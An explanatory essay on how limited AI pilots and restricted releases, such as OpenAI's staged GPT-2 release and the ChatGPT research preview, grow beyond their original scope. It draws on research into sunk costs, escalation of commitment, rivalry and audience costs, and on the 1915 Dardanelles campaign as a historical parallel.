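# How limited AI pilots and restricted releases outgrow their original scope, and how to prevent it

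## What a limited AI release is, and the ways its scope can grow

A limited AI release is any deployment of an AI system with stated limits on who may use it, what they may use it for, how freely the system may act, or how long the deployment lasts. Some are pilots, such as a hospital trying a note-writing tool in a single clinic or a city allowing a few driverless cars on a few streets. Others are restricted releases, in which a developer gives a new model only to a list of approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

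These limits often widen. Sometimes the trial went well, and the people in charge had agreed beforehand what a good result would permit. In other cases nobody was watching the limits, or stopping would have looked like failure. A year later these cases look much the same from outside, because more people use the system for more things in all of them. To tell them apart, one has to look at how the limits came to be widened.

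### The six bounds

The scope of a release is defined by six limits: who uses the system, what they use it for, which safeguards stay on, how much autonomy the system has (what it may do before a person approves), who is affected, and how long the release lasts. The people affected may include non-users, such as a patient whose visit the software summarises.

People tend to describe a release by one bound only, usually the number of users. That is misleading, because one bound can hold still while the others move. Take an invented hospital pilot of a tool that drafts notes on patient visits:

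| Bound | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 doctors in one clinic | the same 20 doctors |
| Uses | visit notes | visit notes and referral letters |
| Safeguards | the doctor reads and signs each draft | the doctor signs the unusual drafts in one batch at the end of the day |
| Autonomy | the tool drafts, the doctor files | the tool files routine notes itself |
| People affected | adults who agreed to take part | every patient of the clinic |
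| Duration | six months | no end date |

If the hospital's board asks whether the pilot has grown, the manager can truthfully answer that it still has twenty users, even though the tool now files notes that no doctor has read, about patients who never agreed to take part.

A developer can also keep some limits strict while loosening others. In 2019 OpenAI was releasing larger and larger versions of GPT-2, a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text), to the public. Meanwhile, it lent the versions it was still withholding to a few research partners on strict terms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement. A partner could use the model only for internal research on approved uses, could not pass it to third parties, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript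 for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period, so permission lapsed unless someone renewed it.

### Why developers and agencies limit releases

One reason to limit a release is to learn while mistakes are still small. Solaiman and colleagues described staged release as a way to use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. A public agency that tries a system in one district first likewise gets evidence about its own population before it commits the rest of the budget.

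Wanting to learn from a release does not determine how small it should be. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that deliberating "in a vacuum" is no substitute for putting a model in front of people, and that a developer can revert whatever goes wrong. On that view, more users mean more feedback, so the desire to learn that supports a limited release at the start also supports expanding it soon after.

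A second reason to limit a release is to give other people time to prepare. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2. It still held back the full model because it thought fewer organisations would copy the work at first and the field would have longer to discuss the consequences. Solaiman and colleagues added that researchers would have time to work on countermeasures, and that the public would have time to get used to trusting written text a little less. Once others have published something equivalent, holding back no longer provides this extra time, and it can be right to widen the release even if nobody has learned anything new about safety.

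The third reason is to keep the power to withdraw the system, which depends heavily on the technical form of the release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked releases on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can revoke access to a model it hosts, but not to weights (the numbers that make up the model) that people have already downloaded. Solaiman judged restrictions on who can download a model unreliable because researchers share files with one another. Hosting also stops protecting a model if its weights leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch.

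### Planned expansion, drift and the ratchet

Planned expansion is growth in scope that meets conditions written down before the release began. A gate is the decision point at which someone checks those conditions. Unnoticed drift is growth that nobody decided on. For example, a doctor tries the tool on a referral letter, it works, and by spring everyone in the clinic uses it for referrals. In a ratchet, each increase in scope is easy to make and hard to reverse, so scope only grows. The people involved seldom recognise a ratchet because every step may be deliberate and well argued.

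Three older terms describe some of the ways scope can grow. Mission creep is the gradual growth of an operation beyond its original goals. The phrase dates from 1993, when the columnist Jim Hoagland used it in *The Washington Post* about the intervention in Somalia. Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. For example, the United States set up its "fusion centers" after the attacks of September 2001 to share intelligence on terrorism, and critics later objected that the centers were passing on information about other crimes. Scope creep comes from project management and means uncontrolled growth in what a project has to deliver. All three terms imply criticism, which makes it easy to forget that widening the scope can be the right decision. Project managers accept that a controlled change of scope can improve the product.

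Four questions help to tell planned expansion, drift and the ratchet apart.

1. *Did anyone write down the conditions for widening before the release began?* People can fit a condition to any outcome if they write it afterwards.
2. *Did the release meet those conditions, or did other reasons take their place?* A pilot may begin with "we extend if the error rate stays under 2 per cent" and end with "we extend because the staff like it". The second reason may be perfectly good, but it is a different one, and nobody had agreed to it.
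3. *Would someone starting fresh make the same decision?* Imagine a person with today's evidence and no stake in what came before. The answer is always partly a guess. It is still worth asking, because some decisions make sense only as a defence of earlier ones.
4. *Can the developer or agency undo the widening?* This has a technical side (can anyone switch it off?) and a practical one (what would it cost, and who would object?).

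With planned expansion, the answers to the first and third questions are yes, and the release has met its conditions. With drift, the answer to the first question is no because no one made a decision, but the change may be easy to undo. A no to the fourth question indicates a ratchet, most clearly when the answer to the third is also no. An irreversible step is not necessarily wrong, but it needs better evidence beforehand because evidence that arrives later cannot be used to undo it. It is best to ask the questions about each bound separately, since a release can pass on its users and fail on its safeguards.

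### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. The first, released in February, had 124 million parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. (The first announcements gave slightly lower figures for the smaller three.) OpenAI worried that people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam in bulk. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

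OpenAI set only some of the conditions for wider release beforehand. In February it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months and announced no further stages. It introduced the phrase "staged release" in May and listed the factors behind that month's step: how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, what uses and misuses had been found, and how strong demand was. It gave no thresholds for these factors. In August OpenAI came closest to setting a real condition, when it wrote that it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. By November it was referring to its "original staged release plan", which makes the plan sound older and more complete than it was.

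It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its condition for releasing the full GPT-2 model or replaced it, because the company never stated how bad a finding would have to be to stop the release. One partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In August OpenAI thought that a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Its own detector in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company called too low for the detector to work alone. However, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and Solaiman and colleagues found talk of misuse on public forums but little sign of anyone with the skill to carry it out. They also admitted that this kind of monitoring would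 miss a capable state or criminal group. OpenAI weighed this evidence and went ahead, which was a defensible judgement rather than the result of a defined test.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the last increase was small and that this favoured release. This was the right comparison, because the 774-million model was already public and nobody could recall it. But when each release becomes the baseline for the next, small increases can add up to a total that nobody assessed. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model, more than four times its 0.19-point gain over the 774-million model.

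Someone with no history in the matter would have seen little left to protect and would probably have made the same decision. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. Other developers had released larger models by November. OpenAI was partly responsible for this situation. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy had stopped being a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the small version, because motivated people could rebuild the rest.

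Nobody could undo the GPT-2 release, because each stage put model weights on the internet permanently. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November, after which OpenAI had no limit on public access left to enforce. The release is best described as a planned expansion whose conditions were so loose that they were certain to be met. It still benefited considerably from the pauses between stages, which gave partners time for their studies and allowed work on detection.

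### ChatGPT: a demo that stayed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research release, free "during the research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). The company said it wanted to collect feedback and learn the model's strengths and weaknesses, and warned that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers. The label "research preview" signalled what to expect but placed almost no limits on the release, since the launch post included no cap on users, no list of permitted uses and no end date.

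People inside OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be small or short-lived. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview, the product's head Nick Turley recalled that it "was intended to be a demo" and that OpenAI was going to wind it down after a month. He was speaking from memory more than three years later, but other accounts agree that expectations were modest. A press report quoted by Willison (2023) describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the tool reached a million within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know that ChatGPT had launched. According to the podcast host in OpenAI (2025), chief executive Sam Altman told staff at the Christmas party a few weeks later that the excitement would die down.

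The ChatGPT preview expanded despite heavy demand. The site kept going down because OpenAI hadn't built the infrastructure to run a product. OpenAI then added a $20-a-month subscription, which kube-dojo's *The Product Shock* dates to 1 February 2023. Turley told BG2Pod that the subscription was meant to manage demand by gracefully turning some people away at busy times. Later OpenAI gave everyone a GPT-4-class model, previously limited to subscribers, and stopped requiring a login. By March 2026 ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, about nine thousand times the highest guess for its first week.

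The ChatGPT launch post set no conditions for widening the release, so there is little to judge its later growth against. The only limit anyone remembers, one month, was never public, and OpenAI dropped it when the service became popular. The expansion was deliberate. Everyone at OpenAI noticed it, and they chose to keep the service up, then to charge for it, and then to open it further.

The third question is harder to answer. ChatGPT's million users in five days showed that the tool was useful to far more people than OpenAI had thought, and a newcomer with that figure might well have launched a product too. But the figure was not evidence about the wrong answers OpenAI had warned of, or about what would happen when hundreds of millions of people relied on them. Competition may also have been a factor. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* gives an account in which Altman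 pushed ahead with the launch partly because he hoped to beat a rival to market, while some of his staff worried that the product was unfinished.

OpenAI has always run ChatGPT on servers it controls and could shut it down in an afternoon, which makes it far more reversible than GPT-2 on Solaiman's scale. In practice, shutting it down had begun to get harder within weeks. Turley told BG2Pod that, once the demo had turned out to be a product, "you can't take the product down every time you're at capacity". Withdrawing ChatGPT would now be very hard for OpenAI, though it can still withdraw a faulty update.

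## Why limited commitments grow: sunk costs, prestige and the fear of looking weak

Popularity, which made ChatGPT hard to switch off, is one of several pressures that make a limited release easier to widen than to stop. The people in charge may also want to justify money already spent, or fear that a rival will overtake them. They may have promised something in public, or believe that retreating would make them look weak. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied these pressures, but mostly in laboratories and diplomatic crises, so applying their findings to AI releases takes some guesswork.

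### Sunk costs and self-justification

A sunk cost is money, effort or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs and comparing only future costs and benefits, but people often treat them as a reason to continue. In 1981 the American senator Jim Sasser defended the unfinished Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

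Carrying on with a disappointing project can still be the right choice. Suppose a hospital has spent £2 million on a note-writing tool that will save it only £300,000 in total. The hospital should finish the tool if that costs another £100,000, but stop if it costs another £400,000. The £2 million already spent should not affect the decision. A growing commitment also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. During the financial crisis, the US government's support for the insurer AIG grew from $85 billion to $172 billion, although government auditors were very unsure that AIG would repay it. AIG did repay, and the Treasury later reported an overall gain.

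Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what has already been put in, despite bad results. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) made the idea famous with an experiment on 240 business students. Each student played an executive at a struggling company that had $10 million of extra research money for one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. About half of the students chose the division themselves, and the rest read that another executive had chosen it. Some students then learned that, five years later, the chosen division had recovered while the other had got worse, and some learned the reverse. All of them then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

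This gave four groups, divided by who had made the first choice and how it had turned out. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13.0 million) after bad results, and 46.0 per cent (about $9.2 million) after good ones. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who later repeated the experiment, give those two figures in *Escalation Bias*. Students who had inherited a bad choice put significantly less into it than students who had made one. After good results, it made no difference who had chosen.

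Staw explained the pattern as self-justification, in which people invest again partly to show that they were right the first time. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how this can become a cycle. Someone who has had a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more, and if that fails too, they have a bigger loss to recover.

Other psychologists think the students' behaviour had less to do with saving face. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) pointed out that people who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas a group that inherits the choice includes people who would have chosen differently. In two experiments, they compared participants who had made the original choice with participants who had inherited it but also favoured it, and the two groups reinvested about equally. If this explanation is right, handing a troubled AI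 pilot to a new manager will change little when the new manager is just as keen on it.

A third explanation comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. A manager who must either write off a pilot today or spend a little more on a slim chance of rescuing it is choosing between losses, and will tend to spend more.

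The experiment also cannot show that the students' decisions were bad, only that responsibility changed them. Armstrong and colleagues noted that the case materials contained no information about future returns, so a student could reasonably defend investing in either division. The failing one, for instance, might need the money more.

The result has also been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's original case to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, people put less into their original choice after bad results than after good ones, the reverse of Staw's finding. Across all seven, they reinvested an average of 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also cited Singer and Singer, who repeated Staw's strongest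 condition with 96 people and found that they reinvested an average of 46 per cent in the failing project.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), reran Staw's research-funding scenario in Polish. Their 365 participants gave more money to successful projects than to failing ones, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. They didn't ask participants to justify their first decision in writing, as Staw had. That might matter, since a manager who launches a pilot normally has to write down why. But Armstrong and colleagues kept this step in their first experiment and still found no escalation.

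Other attempts to replicate Staw's findings have had more success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists the Polish failure alongside a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reported partial support for his findings on responsibility.

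The evidence for the broader sunk-cost effect is stronger. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of 98 effect sizes found clear evidence for it, though its strength depended on the type of decision. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect, but 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. The tendency to overvalue things simply because one owns them explained only about a third of the effect. However, Białek and colleagues cite research in which the same people honoured sunk costs in imagined scenarios but did the reverse when making real choices.

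Some of this behaviour may come from a dislike of waste, or of appearing wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Hal Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

Sunk costs probably sway some people some of the time, and personal responsibility probably matters less reliably than Staw's fame suggests. Students answering a questionnaire also have no career at stake. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied real commercial lending and found that closer monitoring reduced escalation. But it also led some lenders to avoid marking a borrower as riskier, since doing so would have brought in their superiors, and to commit further to that borrower. The manager of an AI pilot can do much the same by recording a serious error as a minor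 one, so that even an honest review board would be discussing misleading figures.

### Rivalry and the dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game that can trap even people who ignore sunk costs. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, bid for a dollar in steps of 10 cents. Ann opens with 10 cents, hoping to make 90. Ben bids 20 cents, hoping to make 80. Ann will now lose 10 cents if she stops, so she bids 30, and so on. The table shows some later points in the bidding.

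| Bid | Bidder's result if the rival now stops | Bidder's result from stopping instead | Joint result of Ann and Ben if bidding ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bids $0.50 | gains $0.50 | loses $0.30 | gain $0.10 |
| Ben bids $0.60 | gains $0.40 | loses $0.40 | lose $0.10 |
| Ben bids $1.00 | breaks even | loses $0.80 | lose $0.90 |
| Ann bids $1.10 | loses $0.10 | loses $0.90 | lose $1.10 |
| Ben bids $2.00 | loses $1.00 | loses $1.80 | lose $2.90 |

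In every row, a bid that makes the rival stop leaves the bidder 80 cents better off than giving up, because it adds 20 cents to the bidder's own previous bid and wins a dollar. If *p* is the chance that the rival will stop, bidding again looks worthwhile whenever *p* × $1.00 is more than $0.20, that is, whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. The money already bid does not affect this calculation, so Ann can reason correctly about the future at $1.10, at $2.10 and at $5.10, and get the same answer each time.

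But Ben is making the same calculation. Each keeps bidding in the hope that the other will stop, and neither has much reason to. From the 60-cent bid onwards, together they owe the auctioneer more than a dollar, but neither ever faces a decision about the total. They can get out cheaply only at the start, by agreeing not to compete or by not bidding.

Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon in the dollar auction. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, likewise describe bids that often climb far past the point where either player could profit. Their experiment had only 23 participants, too few to settle why. Białek and colleagues point to some evidence from outside the laboratory, in research on penny auctions, which are commercial online sales where losing bidders also have to pay.

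A race between AI developers resembles the auction in that a developer pays for training a model whether or not it ends up ahead. Decisions about access can follow the same pattern. Suppose two companies have each restricted a powerful model to approved customers. If one loosens its restrictions slightly, the other can do the same to keep its customers, at what looks like a small extra risk. The first company then faces the same choice. Both may end up with much wider releases than either would have chosen alone, without anyone having decided on the full expansion. Sam Altman reportedly hoped to launch ChatGPT ahead of a rival, which would be a single step of this kind.

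The AI race also differs from the dollar auction in large ways. Coming second is far less painful, because the second-best AI company still has customers and revenue. Money spent on a model usually improves it, whereas bids in the auction produce nothing. Bidders also know what a dollar is worth, but nobody knows the value of leading in AI. This makes it impossible to identify when further spending stopped making sense, and a developer who believes the prize is enormous can justify almost any expense.

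For a limited release, the most important difference is who pays. Ann and Ben lose only their own money. When a developer drops a safeguard to keep up with a competitor, part of the risk falls on users and on people who have never used the product. The developers can thus find the race profitable long after it has become a bad bargain for everyone together, which makes it in one respect worse than the auction. (The closest thing to an auctioneer is probably the chip maker, who collects from winners and losers alike.)

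Rivalry is sometimes a good reason to widen a release, as it was for GPT-2 once other groups had replicated the model. That argument depends on what a rival has already released. A rumour that a rival may soon release something is much weaker support, and two competitors can make such claims about each other at the same time.

### Public commitments and audience costs

An audience cost is the penalty onlookers impose on a leader who backs down from a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea to build a theory of international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He modelled a crisis as a contest between two governments, each of which can attack, back down or hold out a little longer. The longer a leader holds out in public, the more harshly voters at home will punish a retreat.

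Suppose a leader would lose 50 points of political support by going to war, and would lose 10 points by backing down for each week the public confrontation has lasted. After two weeks, backing down would lose the leader 20 points and is much the better option. After six weeks it would lose 60, and the leader would rather fight, although nothing about the original dispute has changed. If the leaders on both sides pass this point, they will go to war over something that neither thought worth a war at the beginning.

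Fearon mainly wanted to explain how audience costs make threats believable. A leader who does not intend to fight will avoid creating a large penalty for backing down, so a leader who does create one gives a rival some evidence that the threat is serious. Fearon argued that democratic leaders should be able to send clearer signals because voters can remove them. Since audience costs can be useful to leaders in this way, a leader may create them deliberately.

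An AI release can work in a similar way. If a hospital director tells the local newspaper that every clinic will have the note-writing tool by spring, stopping after a poor trial means explaining a broken promise. The director could have stopped quietly if the plan had existed only in an internal memo. A public promise can also favour stopping. If the director announces that the trial will end in June unless the error rate falls below 2 per cent, it would be embarrassing to continue without meeting that target.

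In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to trap them, because they preferred to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said earlier. Where the public cared about national honour, it did so regardless of whether the leader had made an explicit threat.

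Experimental evidence is more favourable to Fearon. Michael Tomz (2007) described imaginary crises to American adults, who disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. This conflicts only partly with Snyder and Borghard's view. Tomz measured how people react when a leader breaks a clear threat, and Snyder and Borghard argued partly that sensible leaders avoid making such threats, so the penalty can be real and still affect few decisions.

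The releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT fit Snyder and Borghard's account quite well. OpenAI's plan to publish the full GPT-2 model had an escape clause, so the company could have stopped without breaking its word. Calling ChatGPT a "research preview" committed OpenAI to even less. If it had withdrawn ChatGPT, users would have complained about losing the service rather than about a broken promise. Audience costs probably matter more where someone has publicly committed to a date, a number of sites or a sum of money, as politicians who announce pilots often do.

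### Prestige, and whether backing down damages it

Leaders often fear that if they retreat once, everyone watching will expect them to retreat again. They want to protect their reputation for resolve, meaning others' belief that they will carry through what they have begun. British ministers worried about prestige when they considered abandoning the Dardanelles attack in 1915, and American officials worried about credibility in Vietnam. Political scientists disagree about whether observers actually judge countries this way.

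In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied how governments explained one another's behaviour in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He drew on a psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Observers welcome an adversary backing down, so they conclude that it had little choice on this occasion rather than that it is weak by nature and will back down again. On Mercer's account, adversaries can easily gain a reputation for being resolute but rarely one for being irresolute.

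Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined what leaders and their advisers wrote and said in private about an opponent's threats. His cases were German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. If past behaviour mattered, Soviet credibility should have collapsed between 1958 and 1961, because Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. Press found that Western leaders took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet military power grew. They judged threats by what the other side could do and how much it had at stake. Yet the same leaders still worried about how their own retreats would look.

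Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using statistics on military disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face a new challenge afterwards, and countries that had stood firm were less likely to face one. They also argued that Mercer and Press had looked for evidence in the wrong place. A challenger takes its opponent's reputation into account when deciding whether to start a crisis, so the subject may hardly come up in discussions after the crisis begins.

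The two sides measured different things, and both could be partly right. Private records show what leaders talked about once a crisis had begun, but little about challenges that never happened. Statistics on later challenges can capture those, though it is hard to be sure the retreat was the cause. A country may back down because it is weak, and its rivals may challenge it again because it is still weak. A retreat probably has some effect on what others expect, but a smaller and more specific one than the leaders in Press's cases feared.

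Applying any of this to AI is a further step, because a reputation for resolve matters most when an opponent is deciding whether to test it. A city that ends a trial of driverless cars faces no such opponent, and its residents may mainly want to know that the city can recognise a bad result. Competitors and investors may see a developer's withdrawal as weakness, but they can also look at the developer's products and finances, much as the leaders Press studied looked at armies.

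The individuals who run a release have more reason to worry. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) report three preregistered experiments, with 3,888 people, on how observers react to someone who persists with a losing course of action. Observers trusted people who persisted more than those who gave up, and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. The people who persisted did in fact behave in a more trustworthy way afterwards.

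This fits a suggestion that Armstrong and colleagues mention, that behaviour irrational for a firm may be rational for a manager who wants to keep failures off their record. A manager may be right to expect that ending a pilot will hurt them personally, even when ending it is best for everyone else. So when someone says "we" would look weak, it is worth checking whether "we" means the company, the country or just the person speaking.

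### The pull of success

The pressures described so far are most dangerous when a project is going badly. A successful pilot creates a different pressure, because people come to want more of it. After six months with a note-writing tool, for example, doctors have stopped typing their own notes and may have taken on more patients. The hospital has put the subscription in next year's budget and hired someone to manage it. The supplier has a case study and a salesperson to help it sell a wider rollout. All of them can favour expansion without being stubborn or dishonest, and the patients it might harm take no part in the decision.

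Wallis and Wallis suggest that companies often offer free trials and introductory rates because a customer who has made a first commitment is more likely to accept higher prices later. They offer this as an example rather than a tested result. A public agency may likewise make its real decision about an AI tool when it accepts a free pilot, while the tool appears to cost nothing.

A pilot can also look more successful than it is because people who dislike the tool stop using it. Suppose 20 doctors try it and 8 dislike it and give up. The 12 who remain rate it 9 out of 10, and the 8 who left would have rated it 4. The average rating in a survey of current users would be 9, but the average for everyone who tried the tool would be 7. If the hospital then extends the tool to doctors who never volunteered, their average rating may be lower still.

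A good result under one limit can lead people to relax another. A trial in which doctors read every draft shows how well the tool works with that review. It provides little information about what happens once the tool files notes by itself, but a manager can easily say "the pilot worked" to support both uses. This may be the most common way for a successful release to outgrow its evidence, because the evidence is real and the people citing it are sincere.

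Managers can also err by persisting with a failing project or by abandoning a promising one. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) gave innovation managers scenarios about earlier errors of each kind, and found that the two errors had different effects on how far the managers escalated their commitment to the next project. Two organisations may therefore respond differently to the same pilot results if one regrets dropping a promising tool and the other regrets keeping a failing one.

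Refusing to expand a successful pilot also has drawbacks. If the tool does give doctors more time with patients, every month of delay withholds that benefit from the other clinics. Of all the pressures to expand, success is the most likely to justify expansion, which is also why people are least likely to question it.

### How the pressures sound in a meeting

People rarely say that they are escalating a commitment, and the reasons they give sound reasonable and often are. The sentences below are invented, but anyone who has sat through a project review will recognise some of them. The last column gives a condition under which each would be a good argument for continuing or widening a release.

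| Pressure | What someone says | When it is a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | "We've spent too much to stop now." | The benefits still to come are greater than the costs still to come. |
| Self-justification | "The idea was right. It just needs more time." | The team said before launch how long results would take, and that time has not passed. |
| Recovering a loss | "Two more sites and the numbers will come good." | The extra sites would answer an open question, and the team would accept a bad answer. |
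| Rivalry | "If we don't open it up, they will." | A rival has already released something equivalent, so the limit no longer protects anyone. |
| Public commitment | "We told everyone it would be out by spring." | Other people have made plans that depend on the date, and delay would harm them more than release would. |
| Prestige | "Pulling it now would make us look weak." | The speaker can name who would think so and what that person would then do. |
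| The pull of success | "Everyone loves it. Why should only one clinic have it?" | The trial covered the kinds of people and tasks that the wider release would reach, with the same safeguards. |

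## How limited military commitments became campaigns

Many of the arguments people make in project reviews also appear in war records. Governments keep minutes, telegrams and memoranda, so historians can often tell who argued what on which day. The British attack on the Dardanelles in 1915, the American war in Vietnam and the intervention in Somalia in 1992–93 all began as small operations that the people in charge expected to control.

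### The Dardanelles: a promise to Russia

The Dardanelles is a 35-mile strait between the Aegean and the Sea of Marmara, with the Gallipoli peninsula as its European shore. In 1915 it was the sea route to Constantinople (now Istanbul), the capital of the Ottoman Empire, which had recently entered the First World War on Germany's side. The armies in France had dug in by then, and some ministers in London hoped to make progress elsewhere.

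On 2 January 1915 the British ambassador in Russia passed on a request from the Russian commander, Grand Duke Nicholas, for a British show of force against the Turks. Nicholas wanted it to draw away the Turkish troops threatening the Russians in the Caucasus. Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, promised one that evening, though he doubted it would help much. He told Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, that "we have no troops to land anywhere" and that a show of force might have some effect only at the Dardanelles.

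The reason for the promise disappeared almost at once. Aspinall-Oglander (1929), who had served on the expedition's staff, reports in the British official history, *History of the Great War Military Operation Gallipoli*, that the Russians had defeated the Turkish advance by 3 January. London did not know this yet, but that explains only the first few days. Brucker (1995), in *The First Report of the Dardanelles Commission and the Miswriting of History*, notes that the threat had eased by mid-January, which suggests that ministers had other reasons for what they approved then. Britain could have withdrawn most easily at this point by telling the Russians that the danger had passed, but Aspinall-Oglander records nobody proposing it.

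Meanwhile the plan had changed. On 3 January Lord Fisher, the admiral who headed the navy, suggested a huge attack on Turkey. It needed 75,000 experienced British soldiers from France, a Greek landing on Gallipoli and a Bulgarian advance by land, while old battleships forced their way through the strait. Neither the soldiers nor the allies were available, so Churchill pursued only the naval part. He asked Vice-Admiral Carden, who commanded the squadron there, whether ships alone could force the strait. Carden replied that they could not rush it but might get through slowly with a large number of ships. A week later he sent a four-stage plan that began with the forts at the entrance to the strait and ended in the Sea of Marmara. He thought it would take about a month.

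### A naval attack that ministers thought they could break off

The War Council, a small group of ministers and military advisers, had to decide. On 8 January Kitchener had told it that 150,000 troops would probably be enough for a joint attack with the fleet on the Dardanelles, but that he had none to spare. On 13 January Churchill presented Carden's plan, which needed no soldiers and used mostly old ships.

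The naval attack also seemed easy to abandon. If the forts held out, the fleet would sail away and Britain would call the attack a demonstration. Aspinall-Oglander thought this mattered most to the government. Kitchener gave the same assurance in person, according to *Lord Kitchener and Winston Churchill*, a historian's London Review of Books review of the official inquiry.

That inquiry was the Dardanelles Commission, which Parliament set up in 1916. It examined 35 witnesses over twenty days, according to the International Churchill Society (2017), and published its first report in March 1917. The Commission found that Fisher and another senior admiral, Sir Arthur Wilson, did not object at the meeting of 13 January, according to *The Dardanelles*, a cabled summary in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. A second cable in the archive reports that they stayed silent because they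 regarded the operation as "experimental only".

The option of an easy exit had therefore lowered the standard for approving the plan. An admiral with doubts could let it pass, expecting somebody to stop it if it failed, and ministers could take his silence as professional approval. Fisher told the Commission that the experts "only opened our mouths when we were told". Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister who sat on the Council, said he would have assumed that a silent expert agreed.

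The Council's wording made things worse. It told the navy to prepare an expedition for February "to bombard and take the Gallipoli peninsula, with Constantinople as its objective", although ships cannot occupy a peninsula. Most ministers believed they had approved the attack. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, who read the decision out, thought they had approved only preparations. Fisher and Wilson had left the room before he read it. Asquith later told Parliament that there was "never any excuse" for vagueness because the Council's conclusions were circulated in writing after each meeting (Hansard), but people can still interpret the same written sentence differently. Two days after the meeting, Carden heard that the government had approved his scheme in principle.

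Churchill planned for a retreat. He asked the Russians to hold back their own attack until the outer forts had fallen, so that an early failure would not look serious. He also asked Kitchener to land troops at Alexandretta, further along the Turkish coast, at about the same time, so that the bombardment would look like cover for the landing if the forts resisted. Kitchener had no troops for Alexandretta either, so before the first shot was fired the government had lost its excuse for withdrawing. Churchill had meanwhile told the Grand Duke that Britain meant to press the attack to a conclusion, so the Grand Duke would know if Britain backed out.

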